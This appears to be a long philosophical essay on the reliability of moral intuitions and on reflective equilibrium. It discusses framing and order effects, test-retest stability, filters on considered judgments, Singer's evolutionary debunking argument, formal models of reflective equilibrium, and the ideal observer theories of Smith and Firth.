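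Half the participants were told to think of arguments on both sides and to consider how they would respond if the case were worded differently, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the boxcar cases as the others, but order and wording affected them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who already knew the cases, or among those who called themselves experts on them.

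The effects were no smaller among the philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on the matter before the experiment (about 40 per cent of all the philosophers for the boxcar cases). Wright found that people have some sense of which of their verdicts are stable, but that finding does not seem to extend to these cases. A theorist who wants to know whether a judgment is stable should therefore test it rather than rely on what the person says about it.

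These results call for some caution because the subgroups were fairly small. Only 99 professors who specialised in ethics contributed to the comparison of Switch with the other cases. Their shift, from 26 to 56 per cent, was larger than that of other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier effect on the doctrine of double effect also did not reappear. This time, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second.

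The instability was also concentrated in particular cases. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, crossing the neutral midpoint. The average for Push only went from 5.5 to 5.2. Other experiments in Demaree-Cotton's table show a similar contrast, with no significant effect of order on whether people found it acceptable to push the man. People's verdict on Push is therefore steadier evidence against a conflicting theory than their verdict on Switch.

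One possible defence of the participants is that the first case teaches them something about the second. Reading about the hiker might make them notice that the person on the side track also dies for the sake of others. This could be true of people who had never thought about such cases, but it is a weaker defence of philosophers, since 77 per cent of them already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect.

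### Asking again a week later

A simpler test is to ask people the same question twice. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer and colleagues gave 122 adults five dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. For each dilemma, participants said whether it was appropriate to sacrifice something valuable, such as one person's life, to prevent a greater loss. Their average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, which the researchers interpreted as high consistency.

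Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked at individual verdicts and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about killing one person to save five, and asked them again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). The correlation for single dilemmas was again 0.66 on average, but 49 per cent of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. These reversals averaged 3.56 points, so they were not mostly slips between neighbouring numbers. Just over half of the participants reversed their verdict on at least one dilemma.

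Both findings can be true, because a person's average over five dilemmas can stay the same even if she changes her mind about two of them in opposite directions. The average is useful for finding out whether she leans towards utilitarianism, but a philosopher who uses her verdict on a single case as evidence needs that verdict to be stable. In the least stable dilemma, 20 per cent of participants reversed their verdict, so by the earlier calculation at least 10 per cent of all the answers to it were wrong.

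Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same questions a third time to test whether people had changed their verdicts for good reasons, after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. The sample still included 241 people. If good reasons explained the changes, the new verdicts should mostly have lasted. Instead, those who had changed once were more likely to change again. Only 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma because of thought or discussion, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Some of the remaining instability may come from careless answers, since participants' choices in the online questionnaire had no real consequences.

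Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's judgments about dilemmas, which are hard by design, were about as stable as their agreement with the general moral statements in two widely used questionnaires. This suggests that generality alone doesn't make a judgment stable. Ross would have expected people to be steadier about general statements, but the finding doesn't refute him, because he claimed certainty only for a few basic principles.

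Instability of this kind also matters to people who use surveys to decide what an AI system should do. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that researchers who collect moral preferences for this purpose almost always ask people only once. Someone's answer may therefore guide the system's goals even if they would have answered differently a week later.

### How large the effects are

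Sinnott-Armstrong had argued that the effects of order and wording make moral intuitions unreliable, so that nobody is justified in holding one without further support. Demaree-Cotton replied that he had shown that these effects exist but not that they are large. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if it has a 45 per cent chance of being wrong, but he never estimated how often order or wording determines what people believe.

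Demaree-Cotton made the estimate by subtraction. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, participants read about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. When the buyer was a stranger in the first story and a friend in the last, 88 per cent thought that lying to the friend was worse. When the stories came in the opposite order, 66 per cent did. Demaree-Cotton inferred that 22 per cent of people changed their verdict because of the order, and that 78 per cent would have said the same either way. Across the studies she collected, the average share unaffected by order was about 80 per cent. She was inclined to think this high enough to justify a belief until someone finds a reason against it. She also expected people to be steadier about everyday matters on which they have strong opinions.

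McDonald, Graves and colleagues objected in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) that Demaree-Cotton had left out many studies, and that a difference between two groups does not tell us how likely any one person is to change. If some people would change in the opposite direction from others, the changes partly cancel out, and the groups differ by less than the share of people affected. In the car example, where the figures were 88 and 66 per cent, anywhere from 22 to 46 per cent of people could have given a different verdict in the other order. Demaree-Cotton's 80 per cent is therefore the most favourable reading of her data.

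Researchers have to show both versions to the same people to find out how many individuals change their judgments. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparisons between groups cannot settle how reliable moral judgments are, and then test four kinds of framing effect by showing the same people both versions.

If exactly 80 per cent of people would not change their verdict with the wording, the other 20 per cent would each be right under one of the two wordings. On average, only half of their verdicts need be wrong, so wording alone may produce errors in only about 10 per cent of judgments. Demaree-Cotton's argument can therefore show that order and wording do not make most moral judgments unreliable. But it cannot show that 80 per cent of judgments are right, or that moral judgments are reliable, because the people who would not change may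 all be wrong for some other reason.

McDonald and colleagues' estimate comes from 109 articles with 49,564 participants. They looked only at valence framing, in which a case describes the same outcomes either positively or negatively, as lives saved or lives lost. On average, judgments under the two wordings differed by 0.50 standard deviations. But journals are less likely to publish small studies that find weak effects, and correcting for this reduced the difference to 0.22. If people would otherwise split evenly on a yes/no question, a difference of 0.50 corresponds to a split of roughly 60 to 40 under one wording and 40 to 60 under the other. A difference of 0.22 corresponds to roughly 55 to 45 and 45 to 55.

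The corrected effect is smaller than the one Demaree-Cotton considered tolerable, although McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. They are right that her method hides changes in individual people's judgments, but their own average has the same problem. About 85 per cent of the effects they analysed came from the disease problem or close variants of it, so their estimate may not apply to judgments about lying or promises.

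The remaining dispute is partly about how much unreliability is acceptable. As McDonald and colleagues argue, this depends on the stakes, and an error rate that does no harm in a classroom may be far too high when a doctor is deciding whom to treat.

Some newer work suggests that counting changed verdicts misses part of the problem. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that wording also affects how strong an intuition is, even when the verdict stays the same. This makes it harder to weigh judgments by confidence, because the weights may depend on the wording. Landy, Lemli and colleagues report in *Moral preference reversals* six studies with 719 participants, in which people could reverse their view of which of two actions was morally better depending on how the researchers asked the question.

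### Changes that should make no difference

Each of these experiments holds the reasons for a verdict fixed and changes something else. This suggests a better version of Rawls's condition, on which a judgment should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed but may change when the judge learns new facts or hears new arguments.

Suppose a researcher describes the case again a month later to Farid, the doctor who wanted to draw lots for the hospital bed, using other names and describing Ben's situation first. If Farid now gives the bed to the patient in Ben's position, something other than the merits of the case has probably influenced at least one of his verdicts, and a theorist should give both less weight. But if he changes his verdict because he learns that Anna has only a few weeks to live whatever the hospital does, the change does not count against either judgment, since he based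 each on the facts he had. And if no fact or argument could change his mind, his constancy gives us no reason to trust him.

Anyone applying the test must decide which changes are irrelevant, and people can disagree about that too. In a case by Bernard Williams, a traveller called Jim can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. In one experiment in Demaree-Cotton's table, 53 per cent of non-philosophers thought that Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19 per cent thought so when the story was about "you". Among philosophers, the figure rose from 9 per cent for Jim to 36 per cent for "you". Sinnott-Armstrong regards the identity of the person as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton thinks it may matter, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they do not know about Jim's.

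A theorist can avoid most such disputes by changing only details that both sides consider irrelevant, such as the typeface or the names of strangers. The order in which two patients arrived would not qualify, because Anna's daughter thinks that being first gives her mother a claim. This restricted test will miss some errors, but it does not require assuming an answer to the question being studied. The reformer of 1700 can also pass it without anyone's agreement.

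Some changes of mind involve both new reasons and irrelevant influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael DePaul's radical version of reflective equilibrium, which allows for moral conversion, as when someone adopts the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche and rejects many of their earlier beliefs. Suppose a man becomes a Marxist after weighing Marx's arguments carefully, but would have become a follower of Nietzsche if he had read Nietzsche first. He changed his mind for reasons, but the view he reached by reflection depended on the order of his reading. He can test his new view by reading Nietzsche now, but only partly, because he has already read Marx.

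## Whether judgments should be filtered before reflection begins

Requirements of competence, calmness, confidence and stability exclude some judgments before anyone compares the rest with principles. Some critics think Rawls's conditions let in judgments that deserve no trust, while others think they exclude judgments that a person needs.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt describe the dispute in terms of two kinds of filter. A weak filter excludes judgments with an obvious source of error, such as fear. A strong filter admits only judgments that we have some positive reason to trust. They classify Rawls's filter as weak. Someone who is calm and has nothing to gain avoids two common causes of error, but their judgment may still be wrong.

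### The charge that the filter is too weak

Brandt, who wanted starting judgments to have some initial credibility of their own, doubted that conviction could supply it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he objected that nobody had given a reason to think that the strength of a person's belief matches its credibility. Without such a reason, coherent moral beliefs may be like the chapters of a good detective novel. Adding another consistent chapter doesn't make it any likelier that the murder took place. (Brandt's own remedy, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, was to correct people's desires rather than sort their moral judgments.)

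Kelly and McGrath illustrated the problem with the judgment "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly." Suppose a man called Gregor is calm and sure when he makes this judgment, has nothing to gain from it, and sincerely wants to get the answer right. His judgment seems to meet every condition on Rawls's 1971 list, although Kelly and McGrath consider it "utterly lacking in rational credibility". They add that Gregor could reach reflective equilibrium still believing it, by giving up whatever conflicts with it.

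Rawls's 1951 list of conditions would have excluded Gregor's judgment, because other competent judges disagree with him. But requiring competent judges to agree would also have excluded the judgment of a lone opponent of slavery in 1700, which is a serious objection to restoring that requirement.

Kelly and McGrath contrasted Gregor with someone who starts with baseless opinions about fruit flies and then studies the flies by the best scientific methods. We expect the research to correct those opinions, and any that survived would no longer be unreasonable to hold. Reflective equilibrium offers no such assurance, so Kelly and McGrath concluded that people should begin only from judgments that are already reasonable. This requires a strong filter, and most of the justification for the final views would then come from the filter rather than from reflection. Reflective equilibrium would leave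 open the more interesting question of what makes some starting points more reasonable than others and how anyone can recognise them.

### Whether Gregor's judgment would survive

Knight replies that Kelly and McGrath describe only the start of the process, as do Rechnitzer and Schmidt. If Gregor stopped at a narrow equilibrium, his principles would more or less restate his initial beliefs, but a wide equilibrium demands much more of him.

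Someone who believes that people must sometimes kill a randomly chosen victim has to take account of everything else he believes. Presumably he thinks it would be wrong for a stranger to push his sister under a train for no reason, and he can't pretend to hold that belief less firmly than he does. He then needs a principle that covers many cases and shows how they are related. It would have to explain how often people must kill, why they must choose the victim at random, and how these killings differ from the ones he condemns. Independently plausible background theories should also support the principle.

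Gregor must compare the result with rival views, including human rights and versions of the Golden Rule, which rest on judgments he probably shares. Rechnitzer and Schmidt find it very hard to think of an argument for random killing whose premises are all credible to begin with. Gregor can add exceptions to protect his judgment, but each exception makes his whole position less believable.

This argument is convincing for a man with one strange belief, but less so if his other beliefs support that belief. Suppose Gregor thinks a god will destroy his city unless the priests occasionally kill someone chosen by lot. He can explain both the timing and the lottery, and he will probably not change his mind about the killings until he changes his mind about the god. Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge that their argument relies on assumptions about what people believe, but they think those assumptions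 are safe even across very different cultures.

People can also fail to respond to good arguments. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson discusses the gambler's fallacy, such as believing that black is due after a long run of red. Some people endorse this reasoning when asked about it, and he doubts that a sound argument against it would always change their minds. As a teenager, he rejected a friend's clear explanation of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing doors on a game show, and lost a little money betting against it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt cite the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argued that a sufficiently wide equilibrium would include rules of inference that people have worked out together, and that these would expose the fallacy. Her argument shows that the gambler ought to change his mind, but he may still not do so.

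One of Knight's two further replies is that the method does not lead Gregor to his view, since he held it from the start, and that any complaint should be about the life that produced it. This seems too quick. People use reflective equilibrium to justify beliefs, so it matters if the method can justify a terrible belief, wherever that belief came from.

The other reply is that Kelly and McGrath's comparison works only because they don't say what the baseless opinions about fruit flies are. Knight imagines a scientist who believes that God created fruit flies within the last 10,000 years, and that religion forbids him to consider any evidence against this. Years of research won't make this man's views reasonable. Knight argues that if science can't guarantee to make dogmatists reasonable, it is unfair to demand that reflective equilibrium do so.

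Kelly and McGrath could answer that the scientist breaks the rules of science when he disregards the evidence, so he is not following its methods impeccably. To make the cases parallel, Knight needs a rule of reflective equilibrium that Gregor breaks. Rechnitzer and Schmidt supply one by requiring people to give due weight to reasons against a judgment. But if Gregor says those reasons weigh almost nothing with him, his critics have to say how much the reasons *should* weigh, and for that they rely on a standard of good reasons that goes beyond making his beliefs cohere.

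The defenders concede that they cannot prove Gregor's judgment would fail. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue that a judgment can seem absurd and still be tenable, as with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which many people find bizarre. If Gregor's judgment about random killing belonged to a wide equilibrium, they say, we could explain why we had been wrong to dismiss it. If it belonged only to Gregor's equilibrium, it would be reasonable for him to accept it, while the rest of us could reach our own equilibrium and act on that.

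Scanlon concedes less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we can accept that someone is well informed and has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that the person is justified in holding the resulting principles. This position is better because it lets us say that Gregor is wrong and has no good reason for his view. But it also means that reaching equilibrium is not enough to justify a belief, which is much of what Kelly and McGrath argued.

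A strong filter would not necessarily help. Knight points out that people often have little evidence for even their firmest moral judgments. He is certain that no fellow citizen should starve if others can prevent it. He can mention the pain and the eventual death, but these facts alone do not establish that anyone ought to prevent them. If a strong filter requires facts that establish a judgment, it will exclude some of the best judgments people have. If it requires only that a judgment be plausible in its own right, Knight's judgment passes, but Gregor will say that his own does too.

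### The charge that the filter is too strong

Rechnitzer and Schmidt think that even a weak filter does more harm than good, though they grant that there are some reasons to use one. People often explain mistakes by pointing to fear or self-interest, so judgments with those causes seem less credible. Filtering also leaves fewer judgments to examine, which helps a person who is short of time. Finally, one could argue that a verdict reached purely from self-interest is not a moral judgment at all.

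Critics of filtering object, among other things, that it discards useful judgments. They raise this objection to each of Rawls's conditions on self-interest, calmness and confidence, and illustrate the last with an example from the philosopher Sem de Maagt. When most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who disagreed might well have been hesitant. A rule against hesitant judgments would have excluded that person's judgment, although it turned out to be the one worth keeping.

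Rechnitzer and Schmidt also argue that a filter makes people less willing to revise their views. Someone who begins with only the judgments she is fairly sure of has less reason to change any of them. Reflection is partly creative, and a wide range of starting material, including hunches, may suggest principles she would not otherwise have thought of.

Their last objection is that a filter duplicates work people do anyway during reflection. Oona, the imaginary inquirer, could have kept both her belief about the American economy and her suspicion that envy produced it, as Lewis would have allowed. If she later found good grounds for the belief, she would keep it whatever its origin, and if she found none, the suspicion would count against it. Either way, she would have used the same information the filter uses, without discarding anything she might later need.

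Rechnitzer and Schmidt still exclude some judgments. A person has to be at least slightly committed to a judgment, or willing to try it as a working hypothesis, so nobody needs to consider every conceivable absurd claim. They also leave open whether a filter may be useful when time is short. A hospital committee that has to allocate a bed tonight can reasonably ignore the verdict of a relative who has just heard terrible news, whereas moral philosophers usually have time to wait and ask her again.

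Knight agrees with part of this. He rejects any rule about the content of judgments, even one that excludes only logical and factual errors, because people disagree about what counts as an error and can settle the matter better with all the relevant theories in view. But he keeps most of Rawls's rules about circumstances, because reflection cannot make up for bad circumstances. Someone who thinks carefully about the background theories should notice a logical mistake, unless she is drunk. Before working through an example, Knight checks his own circumstances, noting that it is 9.32 in the morning and that he slept well. He says he has to repeat this check every time he returns to the subject.

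His argument supports a rule about the state a person is in while reflecting, but not the exclusion of every judgment she first made in a bad state. If she decided while drunk at a party that her brother had treated their mother unfairly, she can reconsider that judgment when she is sober, and may still agree with it.

A better argument for excluding some judgments altogether is that reflection may not reduce their influence. Courts exclude certain evidence because jurors may be unable to disregard it, even when a judge tells them to. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, reflection did not reduce the effects of order and wording on moral judgments. Oona's belief may likewise keep its influence even though she suspects envy. A filter avoids this problem when she can identify the suspect judgment beforehand, but it does not remove influences she has not noticed, such as the order in which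 she read two cases.

### What justifies the filter

Anyone who uses a filter should be able to explain why it excludes the right judgments. Suppose Oona adopts the rule that judgments people make out of envy do not count. If she got this rule by reflecting on her beliefs, she could not have used it to filter the beliefs she was reflecting on.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt accept this and propose two rounds. In the first, Oona applies reflective equilibrium to the question of how people should form moral judgments, starting from all her beliefs about it, unfiltered. If the rule about envy belongs to the resulting equilibrium, she can use it in a second round on justice. They think scientists could defend their trust in the senses similarly. A biologist normally accepts what she sees through the microscope without further argument, and a more general round of reflection could justify that habit.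 No particular filter is therefore essential to reflective equilibrium, because the method has to work without one at least once.

This avoids the circle, but it raises the question of why Oona needs a filter in the second round if she could do without one in the first. The best answer is that the two rounds draw on different beliefs. In the first, she relies largely on factual beliefs about what leads people into error, and she can check some of these. For example, psychologists can test whether frightened people do worse at arithmetic or remember less of what they saw. She cannot test her beliefs about justice in this way, so she may have good reason to trust an unfiltered round about errors and less reason to trust one about justice.

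The answer works less well for some of Rawls's conditions than for others. To decide whether anger distorts moral judgment or helps people notice injustice, Oona has to look at cases where angry people condemned something and ask whether they were right. That is a moral question, so her unfiltered moral judgments will help her choose the filter. Once she adopts a rule against angry judgments, it will also exclude later ones that might have shown her the rule was a mistake. Rechnitzer and Schmidt insist that any filter must remain open to revision, but Oona can revise this one only if she sometimes looks at the judgments it has removed.

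### Whether the method settles anything

If people can use reflective equilibrium to argue for a filter, they can also use it to argue against one. McPherson thinks this is a serious weakness, because one reason to want a method in ethics is to resolve disagreements about how to proceed, such as whether to trust verdicts on outlandish cases. These disagreements affect philosophers' conclusions, because favouring plausible general principles over verdicts on particular cases makes it much easier to defend theories such as utilitarianism.

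Wide reflective equilibrium seems to begin without a filter, since it admits judgments about both strange and ordinary cases, and both general and particular judgments. But it also requires people to consider all reasonable arguments, including arguments that some of those judgments are worthless. Anyone who accepts such an argument has to drop the judgments it rejects. McPherson concludes that the method doesn't settle disputes about filters but adds them to the things to think about.

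Scanlon admits that the charge that reflective equilibrium is empty is largely correct. In his reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he describes the method as a "level playing field" on which judgments and principles of every kind compete. He thinks it still has some content, because it conflicts with the view that we can single out some class of judgments in advance as justified on other grounds, and with the view that we should leave some class of considered judgments out of the process.

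This shows that the method is not completely empty. But the first view Scanlon rules out is very close to the one Kelly and McGrath defend, so he takes a side in the dispute about strong filters and needs an argument for it. He can't argue that reflective equilibrium has no real alternatives, because, as McPherson points out, there are views on which a judgment's importance does not depend on the psychology of the person who holds it.

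McPherson also asks what "considered judgment" should mean. If it means whatever a person confidently believes in suitable conditions, it includes some very silly beliefs. Derek Parfit imagined someone who doesn't mind future pain as long as it will happen on a Tuesday, and she might hold this view calmly and firmly for years. Rawls's rule would discount any judgment she stood to gain from, even if she rejected the rule. McPherson thinks it is arbitrary to overrule her on those judgments but not on her view about Tuesdays. A defender of Rawls could instead define considered judgments as those that are reasonable starting points. Almost everyone would agree that we should begin with those, but the dispute about filters is over which judgments qualify.

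One can defend the first definition by arguing that people can only reason from the beliefs they already have. McPherson imagines a woman, Hapless, who holds the view about Tuesdays. She could make her beliefs more coherent by her own standards, or she could switch to our view for no reason that makes sense to her. The first change seems rational in a way the second does not, even though the second would leave her with better beliefs. But McPherson thinks ethics is plausibly a shared inquiry, like science, and scientists do not have to take account of every crank whose views are consistent.

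Reflective equilibrium does not determine which filter to use. It does require people to address the question, since someone who has read an argument against a class of judgments must either answer the argument or trust those judgments less.

### Discounting judgments by their origin

One such argument concerns where moral judgments come from. In a 2001 study, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about moral dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered a personal case, such as pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, than when they considered a similar impersonal one, such as diverting the trolley onto another track.

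Peter Singer used these results in 2005 to argue against relying on considered judgments. He reasoned that our ancestors could kill with their hands throughout their evolution, so people inherit a strong emotional reaction to killing at close range. People have been able to kill by diverting a trolley for only a century or two, too short a time for a reaction to that to evolve. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago or in one that became possible only two hundred years ago. He similarly argued that people feel stronger duties to relatives because genes for helping relatives tend to spread among social mammals. He saw little point in building a moral theory to match such reactions.

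Rawls's conditions cannot exclude these judgments, because a calm, confident and disinterested person may still recoil from pushing the man, as will most other people at most times. Singer was in effect proposing to filter whole types of judgment by their history, rather than single judgments by the circumstances in which someone made them.

The philosopher Folke Tersman suggested two ways to accommodate Singer within wide reflective equilibrium. We could redefine considered judgments to exclude emotional reactions of this kind, or admit the reactions and let Singer's theory about their origin count against them. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would make the second suggestion about any suspected source of error.

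Singer had expected a reply like this. According to Knight, he answered that a version of the method wide enough to allow the rejection of all our ordinary moral beliefs would no longer be distinctive, because it would include the traditional project of building ethics on a foundation nobody can doubt. Knight thinks this confuses being willing to reject every ordinary belief with actually doing so. He expects people who accept Singer's theory to give less weight to judgments that favour their families or that condemn direct physical harm in particular, and perhaps more weight to impartial ones. They would still adjust judgments and principles to each other. In Knight's view, Singer later seems to have conceded the point.

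How much we should discount the judgments depends on whether Singer is right about them, and the brain scans alone do not show that he is. People may also react emotionally when they read about torture, but that is no reason to doubt that torture is wrong. Singer must also show that the difference between the cases reflects only how the killing happens, and that how it happens doesn't matter.

The second premise is a moral judgment, though many people share it. The first is doubtful because the man on the footbridge is used to stop the trolley and the person on the side track is not, a difference that some moral theories treat as important. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that physical contact explains part of the difference in people's judgments, because participants were more likely to equate diverting the boxcar with dropping someone through a trapdoor than with pushing someone.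 But when participants saw the diversion case first, just over half still distinguished it from the trapdoor case, although neither involves touching the victim.

Singer also needs to explain why impartial judgments are any safer. Knight writes that they have less evolutionary baggage, or possibly none. But evolution may well have helped make people care about one another's suffering, and utilitarians rely on the judgment that suffering is bad. If every moral judgment has an evolutionary history, having one doesn't distinguish good judgments from bad ones.

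In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls had held that the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules and the decisions people base on them, not on whether emotions cause moral judgments. On this view, Greene's scans would not by themselves discredit any moral judgment. But Rawls did treat some causes as relevant, since the same paper excludes verdicts that might come from fear or the hope of gain.

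These positions are consistent if a cause counts against a judgment only when we have separate reason to think it leads people into error. Rawls had such a reason for fear and partiality, which mislead people on many subjects. Singer would need to show that the aversion to pushing responds to something that both he and his opponents consider irrelevant. He could show this for physical contact if his opponents agree that a killing is no worse for being done by hand, but not for using the man as a tool, because his opponents think that is what makes the act wrong.

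### How much the starting point matters

Much of this dispute depends on how far reflection can carry people from the judgments they start with. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model of the process that makes the question easier to study. A simulated person has a set of commitments and a theory, and revises them in turn. The model scores each combination on three aims. *Account* measures how well the theory fits the person's current commitments. *Systematicity* measures how much the theory covers with few principles. *Faithfulness* measures how close the current commitments remain to the original ones. The overall score is a weighted sum:

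score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness.

The aims of fitting a person's moral commitments and being systematic often conflict. A long list of exceptions can fit every commitment but is not systematic, while a simple theory may fit only if the person gives up some of her initial beliefs.

As a much simplified example with invented numbers, suppose Gregor starts with ten judgments about killing, nine of them ordinary and one in favour of random killing. To keep all ten, he needs a clumsy theory with a special exception. If he drops the judgment in favour of random killing, he keeps 90% of his original judgments and a simpler theory fits them.

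| Gregor's choice | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score if *a* = 0.4, *s* = 0.3, *f* = 0.3 | Score if *a* = 0.4, *s* = 0.1, *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep random killing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Drop it | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With the first set of weights, he should give up random killing, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt predict. He should keep it only if faithfulness weighs more than four times as much as systematicity, as in the last column.

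The result changes if nine of his ten judgments are bad. Suppose those nine all express the same prejudice, and that a simple prejudiced theory fits them while an equally simple decent theory fits only the tenth. Each theory scores 1 for account, once he has adjusted his judgments to it, and 0.9 for systematicity. But the prejudiced theory scores 0.9 for faithfulness and the decent one 0.1, so with the first set of weights the prejudiced theory wins by 0.94 to 0.70. Reducing the weight of faithfulness narrows the gap. At zero the two theories tie, because the starting judgments no longer favour the prejudiced theory and nothing else favours the decent one.

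Reflection can therefore remove an isolated bad judgment without a filter, but it has much more trouble removing a consistent set of them. A filter would help Gregor in the second case only if it removed most of the nine. Rawls's conditions might not do that, since people can hold a shared prejudice calmly, confidently and without a personal stake.

Elgin gave a reason to keep faithfulness, which someone might want to leave out to avoid favouring people's prejudices from the start. She thought a person could make her beliefs cohere simply by ignoring whatever didn't fit, and that a presumption in favour of her initial commitments helps to prevent this. On Elgin's view, those commitments can still be challenged, but a person should have a reason for giving them up.

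According to DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, the model's alternating revisions always eventually stop. Beisbart and colleagues also found that mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments, as supporters of the method had claimed. But truth is not one of the three aims, so a high score shows that beliefs are well organised and close to the person's initial beliefs, not that they are correct. The scores also depend on the modeller's choice of weights and measures. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) have since numerically investigated models based on this one.

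Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model of a whole community. They guaranteed that each member would reach equilibrium and placed many constraints on how members deliberated, but still found it surprisingly difficult for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. A shared filter might bring people closer together if their differences came from judgments that it removed, but people who agreed on every starting judgment could still reach different conclusions.

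Scanlon advises people who reach different conclusions to ask whether they began with different judgments, revised them differently or considered different principles, and whether one of them made the better choice at each point. If they find that one of them relied on a judgment she had made out of fear, she can give it up then and see how much of her theory depended on it.

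## From real judges to imagined ones: ideal observers and ideal advisers

A filter can only select from judgments that people have actually made. Suppose everyone in a society who is calm, disinterested and well informed by local standards grew up with slavery and accepts it. Then no judgment that passes the filter will condemn slavery. A philosopher can avoid this problem by asking how someone who knew more and favoured nobody would judge, whether or not such a person exists. An idealisation describes how to improve a judge in this way before giving the judge's reactions any authority. Most philosophers who idealise also hold that the imagined judge's approval makes an act right, whereas Rawls used competent judges' verdicts only as evidence.

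### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces the idea of a moral point of view to Hume's "judicious spectator". Hume wanted to explain how people who mostly pursue their own interests can make moral judgments, and why their judgments agree. He suggested that they set those interests aside in imagination and consider how an action affects everyone.

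Hume's friend Adam Smith explained in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) how people come to adopt such a position. Ben-Moshe reconstructs the steps in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. We approve of a man's anger, for example, if we imagine being in his situation and find that we would be about as angry. Other people judge us in the same way, and we learn to see our own conduct through their eyes. Then we notice that the people around us are sometimes misinformed or have something to gain. Since we want to deserve praise and not merely receive it, we imagine a bystander who knows the facts and has no connection with anyone involved. Smith called this bystander the impartial spectator and identified it with conscience.

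An imagined spectator based on experience of one society may share that society's prejudices. Smith accepted some local variation. He noted that manners Russians admired would seem rude at the French court, and he thought each country's manners mostly suited it. But he condemned infanticide in ancient Greece, though long custom had authorised it. Ben-Moshe therefore distinguishes two stages. The first spectator a person forms applies local standards fairly, but in a slave society it may count only slaveholders' interests. A later, universal spectator considers everyone an action affects. It permits most local manners but rules out slavery and genocide.

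Ben-Moshe illustrates the change with John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton wrote that he had often slept in African towns with only a mat for a door, more securely than anyone could in London. He denied that Africans commonly sold their own children. He also tried to describe the feelings of captives who had never seen the sea and feared that their buyers meant to eat them. According to Ben-Moshe, such information and sympathy help a person see slaves as fellow human beings.

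The example shows that someone can escape a local prejudice, but not that the method always leads people out of one. Newton learned much of this while he was still in the trade, so information alone did not change his mind, and Ben-Moshe allows that Newton's conversion to Christianity may explain part of the change. Ben-Moshe also claims to assume only that even slaveholders think they should be impartial among themselves. But a slaveholder can follow that rule without ever considering a slave. Sympathy may lead him to do so, though Ben-Moshe admits that this may not be true of everyone.

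### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern version of the theory in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He proposed that to call an act right or wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a particular way. The observer need not exist. Firth worked out its traits by considering what people regard as faults in a moral judge and imagining a judge with none of them.

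Firth's ideal observer knows all the non-ethical facts. If Firth had also given it knowledge of which acts are right, his definition would have been circular. He also thought it would be circular to limit the observer's knowledge to the *relevant* facts, because a fact is relevant if it would change an ideal observer's reaction.

Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, describes an attempt to avoid this circle. Brandt, according to Firth, suggested starting with an observer who has no beliefs, adding true ones, and counting a fact as relevant if it changes the observer's reaction. Firth objected that the result depends on what else the observer knows. Suppose the observer learns that a man has married, but not that he had been engaged to a different woman. The observer sees no broken promise, so the marriage looks irrelevant. Campbell proposes trying the facts in every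 combination and order, and counting a fact as relevant if it changes the reaction at least once.

This works if the number of facts is finite and the observer's reaction depends only on which facts it knows. Removing an irrelevant fact then never changes the reaction, so we can remove all the irrelevant facts one at a time, and the observer will still react as an omniscient one would. Nobody could carry out the test, since even ten facts can come in 3,628,800 orders, but Campbell wanted only to show that relevance can be defined without circularity.

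Firth also gave his observer extraordinary powers of imagination, which he called omnipercipience. The observer pictures all the facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if it were perceiving them. Firth mentioned the view that people fail to treat strangers like brothers largely because they cannot imagine strangers' joys and sorrows as vividly as their brothers'.

The observer is disinterested, so it does not favour any particular person or group, including itself. It is dispassionate, so it feels no jealousy, personal hatred or similar emotion towards particular individuals. It is consistent, so it always reacts to the same act in the same way. In all other respects it is a normal human being, which matters because nothing else on the list guarantees that it would react to anything. For example, a being could know about every famine in history and imagine each one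 vividly without minding.

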